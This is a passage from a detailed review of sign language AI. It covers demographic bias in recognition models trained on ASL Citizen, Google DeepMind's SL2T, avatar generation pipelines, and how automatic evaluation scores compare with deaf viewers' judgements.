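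The history of these languages makes it harder to decide what counts as local signing. From 1957, Andrew Foster, a deaf African American missionary and Gallaudet's first Black graduate, opened about 30 schools for deaf children in 13 African countries. The schools taught with ASL signs, often in English word order. Ghanaian and Nigerian Sign Language descend largely from this teaching, and ASL also strongly influenced signing in French-speaking West and Central Africa. Signers have since changed the vocabulary and added signs of their own.

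Ghana also has Adamorobe Sign Language, which developed independently of ASL in a village with a high rate of hereditary deafness. Its users have been shifting to Ghanaian Sign Language since children from the village began attending a deaf school. A developer who assumes Ghana has one sign language and collects data from schools would miss Adamorobe Sign Language.

Whitehead (2026) reports in *Kenyan Startup Builds Robotic Sign Language Interpreter* that the startup ZeroBionic has built a robot that turns a teacher's speech into signing, along with an African dataset to train it. Like a television interpreter, the robot starts from speech, so its makers also have to keep spoken word order out of the signing. Whether they succeed will depend on who signed for the dataset and what those people were asked to do.

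### Names of people and places

Sign language systems need some cultural information, such as how name signs work. Deaf people usually have a name sign, which other deaf people give them. In the United States, it is often the first letter of the person's name, made at a particular place on the body. Other name signs describe a feature or habit. Hearing people are not supposed to invent their own. When first mentioning someone, a signer often fingerspells the name and then shows the name sign.

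Name signs are missing from fixed vocabularies, and Desai and colleagues list them among the things that glosses can't represent. To identify the person a name sign belongs to, a translation model needs context, sometimes from several minutes earlier. A model that processes one sentence at a time can't use that context, so it might translate a name sign that refers to a scar as a remark about someone's face.

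The older ASL signs for Japan, China and Korea referred to the shape of people's eyes. Many ASL signers now regard these signs as offensive and instead use the ones that deaf people in those countries use. For example, the current ASL sign for Japan traces the outline of the islands, like the sign in Japanese Sign Language. Some older signers still use the earlier forms without meaning any insult.

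The old and new signs both carry the gloss JAPAN, so the written labels don't show the change. A collection scraped from old dictionaries and teaching videos can include both signs without distinguishing them. A recognition system should recognize both, but an avatar that uses the old sign will offend people. Nobody appears to have published a count of how often replaced signs occur in the main datasets.

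### What chatbots know about deaf people

Many deaf people also find that general chatbots have little information about deaf communities. *We do use it, but not how hearing people think* (Huffman, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of 80 deaf and hard of hearing people and interviews with 11. According to the summary in *SignAlignLM* (İnan, Sicilia and Alikhani, 2025), 44.1 per cent of the chatbot users had difficulty asking questions, and 22.1 per cent were dissatisfied because of the limited support for sign language. Interviewees wanted chatbots to accept signed video, to have more information about deaf communities, and to handle the varied ways deaf people write, including English in ASL word order.

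İnan and colleagues took up these requests, but their experiments measured translation, and none tested what a model knows about deaf culture. In one, they asked a small open model, LLaMA3 8B, to turn the glosses of German weather forecasts into German, and scored the output by the share of single words that matched the correct text. The model scored 24.5 with a plain instruction, 22.8 with rules about German Sign Language glosses, 24.3 with a guide to the notation, and 27.1 with one worked example and no rules.

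They conclude that a model learns more from an example than from grammar rules, but flaws in the rules may partly explain this result. The notation guide includes a symbol for signs that come from "the fingerspelling of an English word", and the rules give the fingerspelled name GLADYS as an example. These look like ASL conventions presented to the model as facts about DGS. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about whether correct rules would help. It also shows how easily ASL becomes the default, even in work that starts from deaf people's requests.

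*The Visual Iconicity Challenge* (2025) tested general models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on the form of 96 signs from Sign Language of the Netherlands and compared the models' results with those of deaf people who grew up signing. Many signs look like what they mean, often by showing a person handling an object, and the best open model tended to miss that person. It also rated signs with a still handshape higher than signs that depend on movement. A chatbot with these weaknesses could wrongly explain why a sign looks as it does.

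A test of cultural knowledge might ask who gives a name sign, whether BSL and ASL are related, or which signs a community has dropped. The developers who would have to judge the answers may not know them. *Exploring Collaboration to Center the Deaf Community in Sign Language AI* reports how people who work in machine learning answered a set of true-or-false questions. Only 31 per cent answered every question about terminology correctly. Many wrongly accepted "hearing impaired", a term many deaf people reject because it defines them by a deficiency. Sixty per cent got the statement "Most deaf people who sign are bilingual" wrong, and 43 per cent of the people who gave wrong answers in that group of questions had worked on sign language processing. Respondents did better on deaf identity, where 69 per cent answered every question correctly.

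### The case for standard vocabularies

Standard vocabularies let teachers share materials and interpreters work in more than one region. Governments sometimes require them. In the late 1990s, the Dutch government made a standard set of signs for schools a condition of legally recognising Sign Language of the Netherlands, and linguists compiled one.

Standardized signs also make tests clearer. *CNSL-bench* takes its signs from China's official National Common Sign Language Dictionary to avoid ambiguity from "regional or non-canonical variants". Each sign has one agreed meaning, and the dictionary supplies a description and pictures to go with the video. This makes the benchmark a good place to start when testing whether a model can match a movement to a meaning.

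A model could get a perfect score on CNSL-bench and still fail in Shanghai, where some local signs differ from Beijing's. If a city relies on that score when it buys software for its hospitals, deaf patients will have to sign in the official way to be understood. Desai and colleagues call this kind of adjustment "linguistic subordination to technology". A standard does less harm when deaf people learn it for formal occasions, alongside their local signs, than when software enforces it everywhere.

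### The case for pooling languages

Most sign languages will not have a thousand hours of video soon, so researchers try to use data from those that have more. In one of two successes that Singh and colleagues report, Dal Bianco and colleagues trained a single translation model on German, Greek, Argentinian and Indian signing together, then trained it briefly on each language alone. It translated three of the four languages better than models trained on a single language did.

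In the other, Lara Ortiz and Padó were translating Spanish text into Mexican Sign Language glosses, and their model had only 3,000 sentences to learn from. They added English sentences with ASL glosses, about four for each Mexican one, and the BLEU score rose from 62 to 85. The test involved no video. Part of the gain may have come from learning general gloss conventions, such as dropping articles and verb endings, which would not show that the output followed the grammar of Mexican Sign Language.

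When a model is trained on unequal amounts of data from different sign languages, those with more data may influence it most. Desai and colleagues' audit included 18 models pretrained on signing. Eight used ASL and eight used BSL, and researchers often then tested them on another sign language. Such a model could do well on handshapes that the two languages share and badly on those found only in the second, and an average score would hide this. Google DeepMind's SL2T, with about a quarter of its data in ASL, could have the same weakness.

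*Cripping AI* recommends modular systems that can support different languages and cultures. Training a model on many languages and then adjusting it to each, as Dal Bianco and colleagues did, partly achieves this if each language has enough data for the adjustment. Shared training would probably help Ghanaian Sign Language, which takes much of its vocabulary from ASL, more than it would help Adamorobe Sign Language. But a model trained on far more ASL than Ghanaian signing could also treat the signs that Ghanaians have changed as mistakes, and a developer would discover this only by testing the model with signers in Ghana.

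## Do the systems work equally well for all signers?

ASL Citizen is useful for studying gaps between groups of people because every contributor to this collection of single signs copied the same seed signer. When a model trained on it does worse for one contributor than for another, the cause is probably how the person moved, how the camera recorded them or how the software processed the video, rather than a regional sign.

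In *Studying and Mitigating Biases in Sign Language Understanding Models*, Atwell, Bragg and Alikhani (2024) published the contributors' demographic details and used them to check two models released by the dataset's creators. I3D works from the video, while ST-GCN receives only the positions of 27 pose landmarks, which the program MediaPipe Holistic extracts from each frame. The team compared the models' accuracy on 11 people whose videos were not used in training.

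Of the 52 contributors, 32 were women. Thirty-two were in their twenties or thirties, and almost half came from the northeastern United States. Most reported an ASL level of 6 or 7, and only two reported a level below 5.

### The gap between men and women

Both models were more accurate for men. The table gives the percentage of videos for which the model's first guess was right:

| Test signers | I3D (video) | ST-GCN (landmarks) |
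|---|---|---|
| All 11 | 63.1 | 59.4 |
| Men (5) | 67.8 | 68.4 |
| Women (6) | 59.1 | 52.0 |
| Twenties (2) | 67.0 | 60.8 |
| Thirties (3) | 56.9 | 53.4 |
| Fifties (2) | 54.9 | 56.6 |
| Sixties (3) | 70.2 | 64.2 |
| Lowest-scoring person | 46.5 | 43.9 |
| Highest-scoring person | 74.7 | 78.9 |

A dictionary app shows a list of matches, which narrows the gap between men and women but doesn't close it. ST-GCN had the right sign among its first ten guesses 93.9 per cent of the time for men and 83.3 per cent for women, so a lookup would fail for about one in 16 of the men's videos and one in six of the women's.

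Women made up 21 of the 35 people in the training data, so a shortage of women can't explain this gap. The team also trained ST-GCN on women alone, and it still did better on men, getting 29.1 per cent right against 20.6 for women. After training on men alone, it got 29.2 per cent right for men and 16.8 for women. Both versions did badly because they had much less training data. But the men in the test were easier to recognise in both cases, so adding more women to the dataset might not help much.

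The length of the videos may explain part of the gap. Women's videos tended to be shorter than average for the sign, and men's tended to be longer. ST-GCN correctly identified 64 per cent of signs in videos slightly longer than average, 59 per cent in those slightly shorter and 49 per cent in those much shorter. Atwell and colleagues also noticed that lighting, background and mouthing varied between signers. Some people repeated the sign, and some fingerspelled the word before signing it.

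With so few people in the test, one unusual signer can shift a group's average by several points. The paper lists each person's score, and ST-GCN did better on the man in 27 of the 30 possible man-woman pairs. If gender made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would occur about 3 per cent of the time. For I3D the count was 24 of 30, and the corresponding chance is about 13 per cent. The evidence for a gender gap is therefore reasonable for ST-GCN and weak for I3D. Atwell and colleagues warn against applying their findings to ASL signers in general.

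### Skin tone and age

ASL Citizen's contributors did not state their race, so the team used software to estimate skin tone from the first frame in which it found a face. Both models were more accurate on videos with lighter estimated tones, although darker tones were more common in the dataset. ST-GCN did comparatively badly on the three darkest tones and the lightest.

The skin tone estimates are unreliable. By default, the software treated most of the videos as black and white, and it assigned lighter tones under that setting than when the team specified colour. It also assessed each video separately, so one person could be assigned several skin tones. Dim lighting could make a person's skin look darker and their hands harder to see.

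ST-GCN receives only coordinates, not skin colour, so any effect of skin tone on its accuracy must come through MediaPipe Holistic, which may place landmarks less accurately on some people. That would matter beyond ASL Citizen, because Google DeepMind also uses MediaPipe Holistic in SL2T. Lighting or the habits of a few individuals could produce the same pattern, and the study can't separate these causes.

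Age groups with more training data did not consistently score higher. People in their thirties were one of the largest groups in the dataset but had low scores, while people in their sixties had the highest. The test included only two or three people from each age group it covered, and nobody in their forties or seventies.

Atwell and colleagues examined how accuracy related to 19 features of the signers, signs and videos, but these did not include race, handedness, the age at which a person learned ASL, or disability. Contributors' self-reported ASL level is a poor substitute for age of learning, since nearly all of them rated themselves near the top. I3D's training included randomly mirrored videos to imitate left-handed signers, but the paper doesn't report accuracy separately for left-handed signers. The study also can't show how well the models handle Black ASL, because the contributors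 copied the seed signer's signs.

### Slow signing and poor video

The team estimated signing speed by measuring how far each hand's landmarks moved every quarter of a second. When the right hand moved far less than usual for a sign, ST-GCN got 24 per cent of the videos right, compared with 64 per cent when the movement was just below average. I3D's accuracy fell less, from 64 to 50 per cent. Very fast signing also lowered accuracy, but by less.

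This might mean that the models would fail people whose hands move slowly because of arthritis or another condition. A simpler explanation is that some people paused for seconds before or after signing, which reduces the average movement in a video. Atwell and colleagues saw such pauses most often in older people's recordings. Removing the pauses before testing would show how much of the problem comes from slow signing.

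Accuracy was only weakly related to properties of the signs themselves. It was slightly lower for signs with a complicated form, signs that closely resemble many others and, unexpectedly, common signs, but none of these correlations was stronger than −0.062 (zero means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one). ST-GCN was also slightly less accurate when a person's right hand moved differently from the seed signer's, with a correlation of −0.029.

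Atwell and colleagues concluded that properties of the video, above all picture quality, predict accuracy much better than demographics do. They used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For ST-GCN, the value was 0.692 for picture quality and 0 for gender. The 0.692 can't be a true measure of influence. It is the highest possible value for a model that is right 52.4 per cent of the time, as ST-GCN was in some of the team's tests, and would mean that picture quality decided every success and failure. Yet the team found a correlation of only −0.037 between poor quality and I3D's accuracy. Probably almost every video has a slightly different quality score, so the score identifies the video and matches it to its own result without explaining that result. The value of 0 for gender is also hard to reconcile with a gender gap of 16 points.

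### Attempts to close the gap

The team first tried changing the labels in the training data, using a published algorithm that weakens the link between a group and its results. This lowered ST-GCN's overall accuracy from 53.2 to 48.2 per cent, and its accuracy for women from 74.8 to 70.5 per cent of its accuracy for men.

They then tried resampling, which means using some training videos more often than others. One version aimed to favour videos of about average length, with this formula:

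P = 1 / 2^z

P is the probability of reusing a video, and z is how far its length is from the average for that sign, in standard deviations. As printed, the formula favours short videos, because their z is negative. It would favour videos of average length only if the software ignored whether z was negative and so treated long and short videos the same.

Another version favoured poor-quality videos:

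P = 1 / 2^(100/B)

B is a picture-quality score that rises as quality falls. A video with a score of 50 has a probability of 1/4, and a sharper one with a score of 25 has a probability of 1/16. These are the results, in per cent, with the gap in percentage points:

| What the training favoured | All | Women | Men | Gap | Women's accuracy as a share of men's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 52.4 | 44.1 | 62.4 | 18.3 | 70.7 |
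| Videos chosen by length | 54.9 | 46.7 | 64.8 | 18.1 | 72.1 |
| Women's videos chosen by length | 54.0 | 46.2 | 63.0 | 16.8 | 73.3 |
| High-quality videos | 47.2 | 39.5 | 56.5 | 17.0 | 69.9 |
| Poor-quality videos | 55.8 | 48.0 | 65.2 | 17.2 | 73.7 |

Favouring poor-quality videos gave the best overall accuracy and the best ratio of women's accuracy to men's, but it narrowed the gap between the two by only about one point. Favouring high-quality videos narrowed the gap slightly more, because accuracy fell more for men than for women. A developer who looked only at the gap could mistake this for an improvement.

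The paper's other results cast doubt on even the small gains. The untreated ST-GCNs in the relabelling test and the main analysis had ratios of 74.8 and 76 per cent, both better than the best resampled model's 73.7. The main-analysis model also got 52.0 per cent right for women, compared with 48.0 for the best resampled one. The baseline in the resampling test may have had less training. Resampling improved that weak baseline, but the study doesn't show that it would make a fully trained model fairer.

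### What an average score can hide

An average score weights each group by its number of examples in the test. Suppose 100 people, ten of them left-handed, each sign the same number of sentences to two translation apps. App A translates 92 per cent of the right-handers' sentences correctly and 50 per cent of the left-handers'. App B translates 87 per cent correctly for both groups. App A's average is 87.8 per cent and App B's is 87, so App A ranks first despite mistranslating half of the left-handers' sentences.

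An update could raise App A's score to 94 per cent for right-handers and lower it to 40 per cent for left-handers. Its average would rise to 88.6 per cent, and its makers could report an improvement. If the testers had included no left-handers, the score would have been 94 per cent and nobody would have had reason to suspect a problem.

Average scores can hide poor performance on some kinds of signing, as well as for some groups of people. *SignGPT* (2026), a paper that shares its name with the British translation project, cites evaluations in which systems with good overall scores were weak at fingerspelling and at transfer from one sign language to another.

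Reporting separate scores is only useful if each group has enough people. In ASL Citizen's test, individuals of the same gender typically differed from their group's average by about 7.5 points. With that much variation, researchers would need roughly 35 people in each group to detect a five-point gap reliably, and ASL Citizen doesn't include that many men. Researchers could still test on all 52 contributors by training a model several times and leaving out different people each time.

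### SL2T's data and its single score

SL2T, the Google DeepMind model that lets people dictate to a phone in ASL, has far more varied training data than the ASL Citizen models. A quarter of its 100,000 hours would be about 25,000 hours of ASL, about 25 times as much as YouTube-ASL contains. Google DeepMind reports that training on many languages, dialects and levels of proficiency together worked better than training on one language at a time. This should help people who learned ASL late, because the training data includes less fluent signing. However, hours are a poor guide to how many people appear in the data, and the announcement does not give the number of signers or describe them.

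The announcement gives one accuracy score for ASL, 70 on BLEURT. That score is an average over the five Certified Deaf Interpreters who signed FLEURS-ASL, so it doesn't measure how well the model works for someone who learned ASL at 30, or for an older Black signer from Louisiana. Five signers are far too few to compare groups, even if each had a separate score. Google DeepMind and its advisory committee of deaf organisations and experts also wrote a joint impact report on the model's capabilities and limitations.

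The model's input could favour some people over others. The phone sends only landmarks to Google's server, so if MediaPipe Holistic misplaces a finger or loses a hand, the translation model has no video to check. If MediaPipe tracks people less accurately because of their skin tone or missing fingers, their translations would suffer too. SL2T may have learned to cope with such errors, and its large training set would help, but a score from five interpreters isn't enough to tell whether it has.

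More people can now find out how well Google's sign language interpreter works for them. It launched on Google's Pixel 11 phones, and Schenck (2026), in *Google expands Gboard's sign language interpreter*, reports that Google extended it on 1 December 2026 to selected Pixel, Samsung and Motorola models. The phones must have Android 17 and a set of features called Gemini Intelligence, which limits access to quite new models. Schenck tells readers that their phone can act as an "on-demand ASL interpreter", a broader use than the one in the title of Glenn (2026), *Google Releases AI Sign Language Tool 'Strictly for Low-Stakes Communication'*.

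### Left-handed and one-handed signing

Google DeepMind worked on accuracy for left-handed people, whom it puts at 10 per cent of signers, and for one-handed signing, which people use while holding a phone. Both need deliberate attention because an average score can hide poor accuracy on either. *Here's how to use sign-to-text translation on Pixel 11* (Yuan, 2026) confirms that the feature accepts one-handed and two-handed signing. The announcement gives no separate scores for left-handed or one-handed signing, so the size of any remaining gap is unclear.

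Developers can easily create left-handed examples by mirroring the landmarks of right-handed signers, much as videos were mirrored in I3D's training. Google DeepMind's announcement does not describe its method. Mirroring works for most single signs but can introduce errors into sentences that use space. If a signer shows a car passing on someone's left and the English text says "left", mirroring moves the car to the right but leaves the text unchanged. A model trained on many such examples may learn to ignore the side. Recordings of left-handed signers avoid this problem.

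One-handed signing is harder to simulate. Someone holding a phone can't use both hands to show a car passing a person. They have to show the car and the person in turn, or set up the person at a point in space and move the hand representing the car past that point. Deleting one hand from a two-handed recording would produce an incomplete sentence, not the one a skilled signer would use. People who can use only one hand have probably developed their own ways of doing this, which may differ from those of someone whose other hand is briefly busy.

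A model tuned for one-handed signing should still recognize the two-handed forms that are common among older Black signers, but only a test with Black signers would show whether it does.

### Who is likely to meet SL2T's errors

Google DeepMind lists remaining errors with rare signs, fast fingerspelling, passive sentences, depicting signs, and tense when the context is missing. In one published example, the translation uses "start" for rugby games that "kicked off" in the past. ASL verbs don't change form for tense, and signers usually establish the time once without repeating it, so a short passage may not contain enough information for a model to determine the tense.

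A one-letter error can distort a whole sentence. When SL2T misread "prey" as "grey", its English translation described a creature that "eats grey" and no longer mentioned a bird. A reader who doesn't know ASL can tell that this sentence is wrong, but many one-letter errors produce a word that makes sense.

An older test gives an idea of how common such letter errors can be. *FSboard* (2024) introduced more than 250 hours of ASL fingerspelling recorded on smartphones. A simple model, which also used MediaPipe landmarks, had a character error rate of 11.1 per cent on phrases and signers that were not in its training data. If these errors fell at random, more than a third of four-letter words would contain at least one. SL2T has far more training data and is probably much better.

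Some users will get more of these errors than others, even if SL2T recognizes every signer's hands equally well. Someone dictating a message about a medicine or a colleague has to fingerspell more than someone arranging lunch, and so will get more spelling errors. Depicting signs are much more common in stories than in ordinary conversation, so a user who tells a friend about a car accident in ASL will probably get a worse translation than one who signs the same facts in an order closer to English.

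## What goes wrong when machines produce signing?

SL2T turns signing into text, so hearing readers see its errors, but when software turns text into signing, deaf viewers have to make sense of the errors. Many systems first translate the text into glosses, then turn the glosses into a moving skeleton of pose landmarks, and finally render the skeleton as a cartoon figure or a realistic person. Each stage uses the previous stage's output, so errors accumulate, as Fang, Feng and colleagues point out in *Stable Signer* (2025).

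### From English to glosses

*Towards AI-driven Sign Language Generation with Non-manual Markers* (Zhang, Shalev-Arkushin and colleagues, 2025) describes a three-stage system for generating ASL. The team came from Apple, Gallaudet University and two other universities. One of the paper's examples is "Do you commute to work by bike?"

| | Signs | Eyebrows |
|---|---|---|
| One sign per English word | DO YOU COMMUTE TO WORK BY BIKE | Neutral |
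| The team's ASL version | (point at the other person) TEND COMMUTE WORK BICYCLE | Raised |

The ASL version of "Do you commute to work by bike?" has no signs for "do", "to" or "by". The sign TEND expresses the habit, which English conveys through the present tense. Without raised eyebrows, the same signs would mean "You commute to work by bike". The words that both versions share come in the same order, so this sentence is a better test of facial expression than of word order.

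The system gets its glosses from GPT-4o, a 2024 language model. The team gave it nearly 1,500 English sentences and their glosses from the annotated ASL corpus that Neidle and colleagues maintain, and told it to use only glosses from a fixed list. Its output scored 27.6 on BLEU-4 against the linguists' glosses. Adding written rules of ASL grammar lowered the score to 26.5. The rules for German Sign Language glosses also failed to help in İnan and colleagues' experiment.

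The team removed depicting signs from the data because there were too few examples. Given "A car drives slowly past a person", the system can't move a vehicle handshape past an upright finger, so it would have to string together ordinary signs, probably in something close to English order. A newer language model might order the glosses better, but it couldn't add a sign missing from the list.

Some of the facial grammar is lost between the first stage and the second. GPT-4o also labels each English sentence as a yes/no question, a "who" or "when" question, a conditional or a negative. About a fifth of the sentences it labelled negative were not grammatically negative, and many of these expressed a negative feeling, such as "Why do you hate video games?" The second stage adjusts the eyebrows only for the two kinds of question and has no step to add the eyebrow movement or headshake that would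 mark conditionals and negatives.

Newer systems skip glosses and go directly from text to movement, but they can still learn spoken-language structure from their training data. In *SignFLIP*, An, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained such a system for ASL and CSL. They acknowledge that the signing in one of their datasets, CSL-Daily, began as written text.

### From glosses to movement

Zhang and colleagues' system then looks up each gloss in a collection of 12,681 recorded signs. When it finds several recordings of a sign, it picks the one that starts closest to where the previous sign ended, using this distance:

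d = α₁‖b₁ − b₂‖² + α₂‖f₁ − f₂‖² + α₃‖h₁ − h₂‖²

Here b, f and h are the positions of the body, face and hands, 1 marks the last frame of the previous sign, and 2 marks the first frame of the next. The α values set how much each part counts. The smallest d gives the smoothest join.

The formula does not account for meaning. Zhang and colleagues note that recordings of BIG can show different sizes, and that a sign may have both a current form and an outdated one. The software could therefore choose an old, offensive sign for a country because it starts in a convenient place. It can also combine recordings of several people in one sentence, so the result may not match how any one person signs.

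Signers recorded these clips one sign at a time, but Imai and colleagues found that signs are much shorter in conversation than in isolation. Blending the ends of the clips smooths the joins but doesn't change the rest of each sign. The joins were worst in fingerspelling, where the hand jumped between letters. One deaf viewer called it "very laggy" and suggested not spelling words out.

### Why learned movement is too small

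Systems that learn to generate movement, instead of joining recordings, can produce positions that no signer used. Many train by comparing each predicted position with the recorded one and minimising the squared difference. Suppose that half of the training videos show a car 20 centimetres to the signer's left and half show it 20 centimetres to the right. A model that always puts the car on the right is exact half the time and 40 centimetres off the other half, so its average squared error is (0 + 1,600) / 2 = 800. A model that always puts it in the middle is 20 centimetres off every time, so its average squared error is 400. Training therefore favours the middle.

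When some signers straighten a finger and others bend it, or when signers begin a movement at different moments, the model averages the differences and learns small movements and half-formed handshapes. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues call this regression to the mean and list it as a common fault of early systems that generated movement directly from text.

Averaged hand poses are still a problem in recent work. An and colleagues used a close relative of squared error and added an extra penalty for misplaced fingers, but the generated hands still "tend to collapse toward mean poses". They suspect that their system's language model also contributes by favouring smooth, averaged output.

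Some newer systems can avoid averaging all the possible movements for a sentence. Some build the sentence from learned units of movement, while others use diffusion, which starts from random noise and refines it step by step into one plausible movement. But Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues report that early versions of the learned units captured large torso movements better than the details of the hands and face, which carry most of the meaning.

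### Whose face and whose signing

The last stage turns the skeleton into a person. Zhang and colleagues' software takes a signer's identity as an input, so it can show different people making the same movements. *SignNet-1M* (2026) did the same to create training data. Fourteen native ASL signers compared its altered videos with the originals and accepted 94.8 per cent of those in which one person's signing appeared on someone else.

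An avatar's face and its signing can come from different people. A developer can offer avatars of several races that all sign the same way. An avatar with a Black person's face that never uses Black ASL would look inclusive to a hearing client, but it would leave out the variety that many Black signers use. Using a person's face also requires their consent. Zhang and colleagues couldn't tell which people in their main video dataset had agreed to appear in publications, so they trained extra models on two people who had.

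Hearing clients are also poor judges of the signing. *Diverse Signer Avatars with Manual and Non-Manual Feature Modelling* (2025) tested software that varies the signer's appearance. Five native BSL interpreters rated six sequences, and the best of three methods scored only 5.47 out of 10 for accuracy and 4.07 for realism. The study also found that videos that looked good to non-signers were not necessarily accurate.

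Deaf viewers care about appearance too. In *PHOSA* (2026), when deaf participants judged the looks of a photorealistic signer and a plain 3D model with the same movements, they chose the photorealistic signer 84 per cent of the time. Zhang and colleagues' participants also leaned towards realistic signers, though some thought cartoon styles would suit children's content or advertisements if the hands and face were clear.

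### Scores that reward the wrong signing

Most developers check generated signing by translating it back into text, a method called back-translation. This method can miss unnatural signing, and Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues point out that an error made by the translation model can be mistaken for an error in the signing. The text also can't show whether the facial expressions were correct. The translation model SHuBERT+ByT5 preferred a statement for nearly every signed question, so a model like it might produce the same English whether or not the avatar raised its eyebrows.

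Jiang, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningful Pose-Based Sign Language Evaluation*, compared automatic scores with deaf people's judgements. They hired 13 native deaf signers of Swiss German, French and Italian sign languages, who gave 11,471 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. The videos showed only moving skeletons, so an attractive figure couldn't influence the ratings.

The study tested two versions of sign.mt, an open system that reorders and drops words by rule, then joins dictionary signs. The first version fingerspelled any word missing from its dictionary, which frustrated the raters so much that the researchers made a second version that left those words out. The third system, Sockeye, learned movement by minimising squared error.

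| | Deaf raters (0–100) | Back-translation BLEU-4 | Average distance from human signing | Hands-only distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human signing | 76.55 | 15.05 | – | – |
| sign.mt, first version | 22.00 | 3.46 | 0.60 | 5,172 |
| sign.mt, second version | 30.12 | 6.89 | 1.65 | 4,509 |
| Sockeye | 5.05 | 3.44 | 0.29 | 11,880 |

Sockeye and the first version of sign.mt had almost the same BLEU-4 score under back-translation, though deaf raters scored sign.mt more than four times as high. Sockeye looked like the best system on average distance, where lower is better. This measure compares landmark positions much as Sockeye's training did, so the cautious movement Sockeye learned also scores well on it.

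The dictionary systems did better with deaf raters because a person had made each sign, but even the better one was far below human signing. Sockeye was a fairly simple model, so its score is weak evidence of how well the best learned systems perform.

The hands-only distance allows for differences in speed and heavily penalises missing hands. Its correlation with the raters' scores was 0.76, about the same as the raters' with one another (0.77). But it mostly separated good systems from bad ones. Among sentences from the same system, its correlation with the ratings was 0.04 to 0.26. It also ignores the face, so an avatar could sign a yes/no question with a blank expression and its score would be no worse.

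Jiang and colleagues recommend using back-translation differently, by measuring the probability that the translation model assigns to the original sentence, given the signing. This gave more consistent results than BLEU-4, with an overall correlation of 0.42 against 0.21. *A Critical Study of Automatic Evaluation in Sign Language Translation* found that language models used as judges in place of BLEU recognise paraphrases better but can favour text that a language model has reworded.

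### How small the human checks are

SignFLIP's back-translation scores were about twice those of the best earlier model that An and colleagues tested, at 7.10 against 3.95 for ASL and 9.75 against 4.87 for CSL. But when two professional signers rated 15 samples from 1 to 5, the average was only 1.69 for ASL and 1.94 for CSL. Real signing shown as the same kind of skeleton scored only 3.48 and 3.44, so the skeletons were hard to read. Two people can't establish the exact size of the gap between generated and real signing, but it is wide enough to cast doubt on the improvement in back-translation.

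Many other tests are about as small. *RoboSTAR* (2026), which generates signing for humanoid robots, had four fluent signers rate 15 sentences. They gave each sentence one overall score covering accuracy, handshape, naturalness and fluency, so a developer can't tell from a low score what to fix.

In *SeRV* (2026), five professional ASL signers saw each of 20 English sentences and chose which of three avatars conveyed it best. Because the signers already knew the meaning, this doesn't measure whether a viewer would understand the signing, and an avatar could be chosen even if all three were poor. *Naturalness-guided Manifold Flow Matching for Sign Language Production* (2026) also counted how often five CSL signers selected each version.

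*Co-creation for Sign Language Processing and Machine Translation* (2025) lists some older projects that were even less careful. One had three deaf evaluators and two who were not deaf, while others had no deaf participants or don't state how many took part.

Larger tests are possible. In *SignGPT*, 12 deaf ASL users rated signed responses to 1,000 questions, with three people judging each. All the raters were between 20 and 30, so the results may not apply to older signers. Jiang and colleagues' raters judged about 100 examples an hour for roughly 40 dollars, which suggests that cost is not the main reason for testing only 15 examples.

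Jiang and colleagues' raters agreed only modestly on how good the signing was, and the same person often gave a different score when shown an example again. Mercanoglu Sincan and colleagues add that deaf signers, interpreters and linguists may have different priorities, and that there is no standard for how well an evaluator must sign.

### What deaf viewers understood

Zhang and colleagues recruited 30 deaf and hard of hearing people whose main language was ASL, and in the first part of the study asked them to rate short videos. Participants found 60.0 per cent of the videos easy or very easy to understand when the software put a real person's recorded movements on a synthetic signer, and 21.1 per cent when it joined dictionary signs from human-written glosses. Most of the difference must come from the movement, since the software's last stage was the same in both cases.

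In the second part, participants wrote English translations of videos, then saw the intended sentence and rated the signing. Three of the researchers scored the translations from 0 to 4. Translations averaged 3.89 for videos of real signers and 3.42 for videos from the full system, so viewers could often understand the generated signing. But a translation that turned a question into a statement could still score 3, so the scale penalized errors in facial grammar only lightly.

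The system scored 3.55 without eyebrow movements, and adding them made no statistically significant difference. Participants saw the same three questions with and without the movements, so understanding one version may have helped them understand the other. The eyebrows may also have been hard to see because the videos were blurry.

GPT-4o's glosses unexpectedly led to better translations than the human-written ones, which averaged 3.15. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some of the human glosses came from longer stories and made little sense alone. GPT-4o's glosses may also have been closer to English, which could have helped because half the participants rated their English as excellent and the test measured how well their translations matched an English sentence. The study can't separate these explanations.

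*Evaluation of a Sign Language Avatar on Comprehensibility, User Experience & Acceptability* (Wasserroth, Kojic and colleagues, 2025), a German study, tested an avatar on train announcements. Nine expert signers, seven of them deaf, watched six pre-recorded sentences in German Sign Language (DGS) through an augmented reality headset. They repeated what they had understood, and interpreters translated this into German. On average, participants understood less than half of the sentence parts.

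The avatar had no mouthing and kept the same facial expression throughout, which participants found unpleasant. Without mouthing, the DGS sign for Hannover is identical to the one for "blue". Some participants also understood "3" instead of "13" because the handshapes were hard to tell apart. The headset caused some of the misunderstandings, since people sometimes missed the start of a sentence while looking at the menu. The team had too little DGS expertise to validate its scoring fully, so it treated the scores as a guide and did no statistical tests on them.

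*Enhancing Portuguese Sign Language Animation with Dynamic Timing and Mouthing* (2023) found that adding mouthing made an avatar's signing easier to understand and more natural, and that viewers preferred it. Mouthing comes from spoken language, so removing every spoken-language feature to make signing more authentic would make it harder to understand.

Attitudes toward machine-produced signing depend on more than its quality. Wasserroth and colleagues cite research in which people who learned to sign early were less interested in avatars, and focus groups that accepted avatars more readily as a supplement to interpreters, used in places that had none. One of Zhang and colleagues' participants couldn't wait to use the technology, while another found it "too complicated to understand the ASL signer" but still thought it could be useful for some purposes.

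### Avatars in public use

VLibras is the best-documented deployed system that produces a signed version of a spoken language. Its developers at the Federal University of Paraíba tested it with deaf people several times and described the tests in UFPB's *Relatório de Avaliação da Solução VLibras pela Comunidade Surda* (2015). Years later, Silva and colleagues and Oliveira and colleagues still found Portuguese structure in its output, so this testing did not ensure Libras grammar. Both teams analysed the signing themselves, which is good evidence about its structure but doesn't measure how much of it deaf visitors to a website understand.

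The evidence on China's digital sign presenters is thinner. The avatar tests described in Sixth Tone suggest that the main Chinese avatars rely on spoken-language structure, but the tests didn't evaluate digital presenters' signing on television. Deaf viewers have had difficulty with the signing of human interpreters on official news. This is a reason to worry about avatars trained on those broadcasts, but it isn't evidence of how well any avatar signs.

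### The case for narrow uses

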